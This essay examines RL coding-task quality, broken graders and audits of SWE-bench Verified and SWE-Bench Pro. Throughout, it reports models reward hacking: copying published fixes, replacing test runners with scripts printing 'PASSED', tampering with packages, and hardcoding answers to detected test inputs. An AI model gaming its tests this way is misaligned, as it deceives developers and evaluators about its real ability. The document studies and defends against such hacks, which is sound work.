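Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a company that sells software-engineering tasks, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. If so, a $200 task with a broken grader could waste twelve times its price in compute. But Mechanize has an interest in making this argument, since the argument makes expensive tasks look like good value.

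Judging by Xiaomi's figures, using a task once seems to cost much less than $2,400. The company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, with 1,568 prompts per step. Its report charts 30 steps, so each prompt and its 16 rollouts cost at most about $55. At that rate, a developer would have to use a task more than 40 times to spend $2,400 on training with it. Careful checking is therefore most worthwhile for tasks that a developer uses many times. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse website copies for later models, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies.

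### Quality control

Interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. Contractors may have a language model write the tasks. A researcher at a developer complained that many suppliers quickly generate website copies that are too buggy to be useful.

The first version of a grader can usually be hacked, so suppliers have to test and repair it many times. They often don't know exactly how developers use their products, and they probably never see most of the training transcripts in which new exploits would appear. Those transcripts may be the most useful evidence for repairing graders, but developers who share them could reveal how they train their models.

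The buyer can measure a task's pass rate automatically, but may not discover a fault in the grader until well into training. Barber and Denain report no supplier that deliberately exploits this, but careless work would also get through.

### What a minimum pass rate can show

Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The second rule is looser, since one success in 128 is 0.8 per cent. One person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 per cent, because the model may learn to solve some of the 0 per cent tasks later in training.

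The table shows how often a task would meet the looser rule.

| Chance of passing on one rollout | At least one pass in 64 | At least one pass in 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 27% | 47% |
| 1% | 47% | 72% |
| 3% | 86% | 98% |

These figures are the same for honest solutions and exploits, so increasing the rollouts from 64 to 128 finds more of the very hard tasks but also lets in more of the broken ones.

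Such a pass can reveal little, as SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of 731 coding tasks, shows. When Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the set in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, they found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, word for word, on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those 351 tasks. It could apparently solve about two thirds of them without copying, but the original passes didn't show which ones.

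Chance variation between runs probably explains little of the drop. Dan and colleagues describe a separate repair of the same benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while only 15 failures became passes.

The 237 tasks also weaken the case for the proposed remedy. The model copied the answers even though it could solve these tasks honestly, so solvable tasks did not stop it from cheating when cheating was easy.

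One founder's answer to impossible tasks was a blind solve, in which a second person attempts the task without help from the first. If this person works honestly and the grader accepts the result, the task has an honest solution that earns the reward. A blind solve doesn't show that the current model can find that solution. To confirm that, someone has to read a passing transcript and check that the model did the work. Even then, the grader might accept exploits.

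Dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 per cent leaves a similar gap. If the model can pass a task only with an exploit, the task stays in training until the model has learned to use the exploit in about 70 per cent of its rollouts.

Overly strict tests can also make an easy task look like a frontier task. Suppose the tests accept a correct solution only if it uses a certain function name, which the model chooses 40 per cent of the time. Even if the model always writes correct code, its pass rate will be 40 per cent, and a developer would keep the task. Training would then teach the model the function name.

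### When correct solutions fail

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects, contains tasks with this fault. OpenAI selected the set in 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

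In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task was to change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails immediately. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for something the description left out. The original change behind one SymPy task fixed three problems, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

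A test like this turns a solvable task into one that a model can pass honestly only by luck. Otherwise, a model that writes what the description asks for earns 0. It can still earn a reward by remembering the fix from its earlier training or, if the environment allows it, by finding the published fix or tampering with the tests.

OpenAI found signs of this last route. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly when the Django project had added it. Unlike the deliberate conflicts between tests and instructions in ImpossibleBench, these conflicts arose by accident and remained after an expert review.

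The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 often failed. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. The true total could be higher because this audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

This selection is useful for studying saturation, however, because dynamic sampling, like the audit, mostly leaves out tasks that the model solves consistently. If the other 362 tasks were sound, removing them would raise the share of flawed tasks from 16 to 59 per cent, which is the kind of shift behind the worry about saturation.

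The comparison is approximate, because dynamic sampling would also discard the tasks that o3 never passed, and because a flawed task causes this kind of harm only if the model finds an exploit for it.

### The audit and repair of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). In another, human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so the estimate may miss faults that the filter overlooked.

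The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks were sound, at least 10 percentage points of that final score came from broken ones. Models could have passed these by submitting incomplete fixes that weak tests didn't catch, by guessing what the tests checked for, or by copying solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

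Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, then repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and discarded 89. Scale AI was for years one of the largest suppliers of training data, so their report gives a rare public view of quality control at such a company.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never mentions | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
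| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading setup or container | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 tasks is much higher than OpenAI's estimate partly because it includes tasks with only small changes. On 223 tasks, the only specific repair was to the grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite.

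When a reviewer's complaint about an instruction proved right, an engineer corrected it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. Dan and colleagues kept the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This blind solve guards against the fault in the Pylint task.

The work was not very expensive. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the final round of audits flagged. At an assumed $100 per hour, that is about $200 per flagged task, less than a tenth of Mechanize's estimate for compute.

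Dan and colleagues also changed how grading works. The original system ran the tests in the sandbox the agent had just used, so an agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. The new system copies only the agent's code changes into a clean container and runs the tests there. It also blocks all network access except the connection to the model. With the network closed, some agents altered the stored copies of software packages their code depended on, or supplied fake versions. The clean container discards these changes too.

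### When wrong solutions pass

Weak tests are harder to notice than over-strict ones, because a wrong solution that passes draws less attention than a good solution that fails. OpenAI's agents named low test coverage as the main fault in 4.1 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while its human reviewers did so in 9.4 per cent.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for weak tests by having Claude models write patches designed to pass without solving the problem. Rajan then compared the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the reference fix, because some passing patches did solve the problem. When the attacking model had not seen the reference fix, 31 per cent of its passing patches were that fix.

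Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8 per cent. Both models saw the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0 per cent. Some of the differing patches may be valid alternatives, but others were clear cheats, including one that checked whether certain test functions were running and changed its behaviour only for them.

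Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2 and found exploits on 23. In one, a program meant to rewrite search queries was only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. In another, a security option rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. In some of these attacks, Sonnet 5.5 could read the tests.

The repair process partly explains why weak tests remained. One of its two final audits compared instructions, tests and reference solutions without running anything, and the other examined only failed attempts. The engineers wrote no new tests, so they usually discarded a task when they found a weak test in it.

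Models do not always submit exploits, even when a grader would accept them. Rajan checked this in data from SWE-smith, a public set of coding tasks with planted bugs, whose creators had trained a model on solutions that passed the tests. Of 873 such solutions that differed from the reference fix, a model reviewer judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong. The rate was 5.4 per cent in a similar sample from a second public set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3 per cent in a third, Open-SWE-Traces. No human checked these judgements, and two model reviewers disagreed on some of the SWE-smith solutions, giving a range of 6.4 to 10.5 per cent for that set.

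Some of the wrong solutions were incomplete fixes, but others were clearly exploits. One detected the random numbers that the tests used and returned answers from a prepared table.

If all the other solutions in the SWE-smith sample were honest, honest passes outnumbered wrong ones by about 13 to 1. In the three-behaviour model, that ratio would favour honest solutions as training continued. But even with that average, nearly every pass on some tasks could be wrong. In Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan found two tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so a patch that did not address the problem earned full reward.

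### From public benchmarks to private tasks

Commercial coding tasks may have similar faults, because developers probably make many of them in a similar way. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an open project that turned 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub into 21,336 tasks, and expect that AI developers automate the process in much the same way. SWE-rebench accepts a task if at least one test fails before the published fix is applied, and the fix makes every failing test pass without breaking any others. This check confirms that the published fix passes, but not that other correct solutions pass or that wrong ones fail, so it would accept the Pylint task.

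Private tasks could still be better or worse than public ones. A buyer can pay for repeated attempts to break a grader, and experts can write tasks for training instead of adapting them from old projects. But outside researchers have spent years finding faults in the public benchmarks, and only the buyer and supplier can check a private task. Code is also only part of the market, and the audits contain little evidence about office tasks such as filing expense reports, where the grader may be a language model with a marking scheme.

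The interviews cannot fill this gap, because founders have a reason to stress how carefully they work, and Barber and Denain's article gives no fault rate for any supplier's tasks.

### How developers repair their environments

AI developers have begun to describe how they repair training tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* describes agents that were asked to fix an old version of a software package and instead installed a newer version and copied the fix from it. Other agents downloaded the corrected file or read the online discussion of the bug. To prevent this, Xiaomi removed later versions from the project's history, deleted build logs and compiled files that might reveal the solution, and blocked network access.

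*IQuest-Q1* (2026), another developer's report, describes similar preparation, but that developer leaves confirmed hacks out of training. Leaving a hack out neither encourages nor discourages it, whereas giving it zero reward, as Xiaomi does, makes it less likely.

The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of hack the team dealt with, including leaked reference answers, lookup tables and constant answers that earned some reward.

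Anthropic has also renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour, and warns that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models improve.

These accounts contain few measured effects on hacking. Xiaomi's low hack rate, for example, reflects both its penalties and its repairs. Rajan mentions two training comparisons by other researchers. In one, strengthening the tests in three public training sets reportedly led to gains. In the other, on simple Python problems, leaky tests changed the final score by only 0.20 percentage points. These results measure how well a model performs, not how often it hacks.

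Repairs can also go wrong. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, 61.9 per cent of the tests rejected the reference fix. Adding such a test could make a task with a loophole impossible to solve honestly. In one experiment, a model used as a judge rated seven tasks as fully repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

None of these developers has published a comparison that varies the number of solvable tasks while keeping the graders the same, so their accounts cannot show whether buying more tasks reduces reward hacking.

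Repairing graders can also reveal that a developer has fewer frontier tasks than it thought. Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so the set would give it almost no training signal. Weaker models could learn more from it, although even Claude Haiku 5.5 passes 87.2 per cent. Some tasks that looked difficult before the repair were broken. The developer may therefore need to buy harder tasks, and has to check their graders as well.
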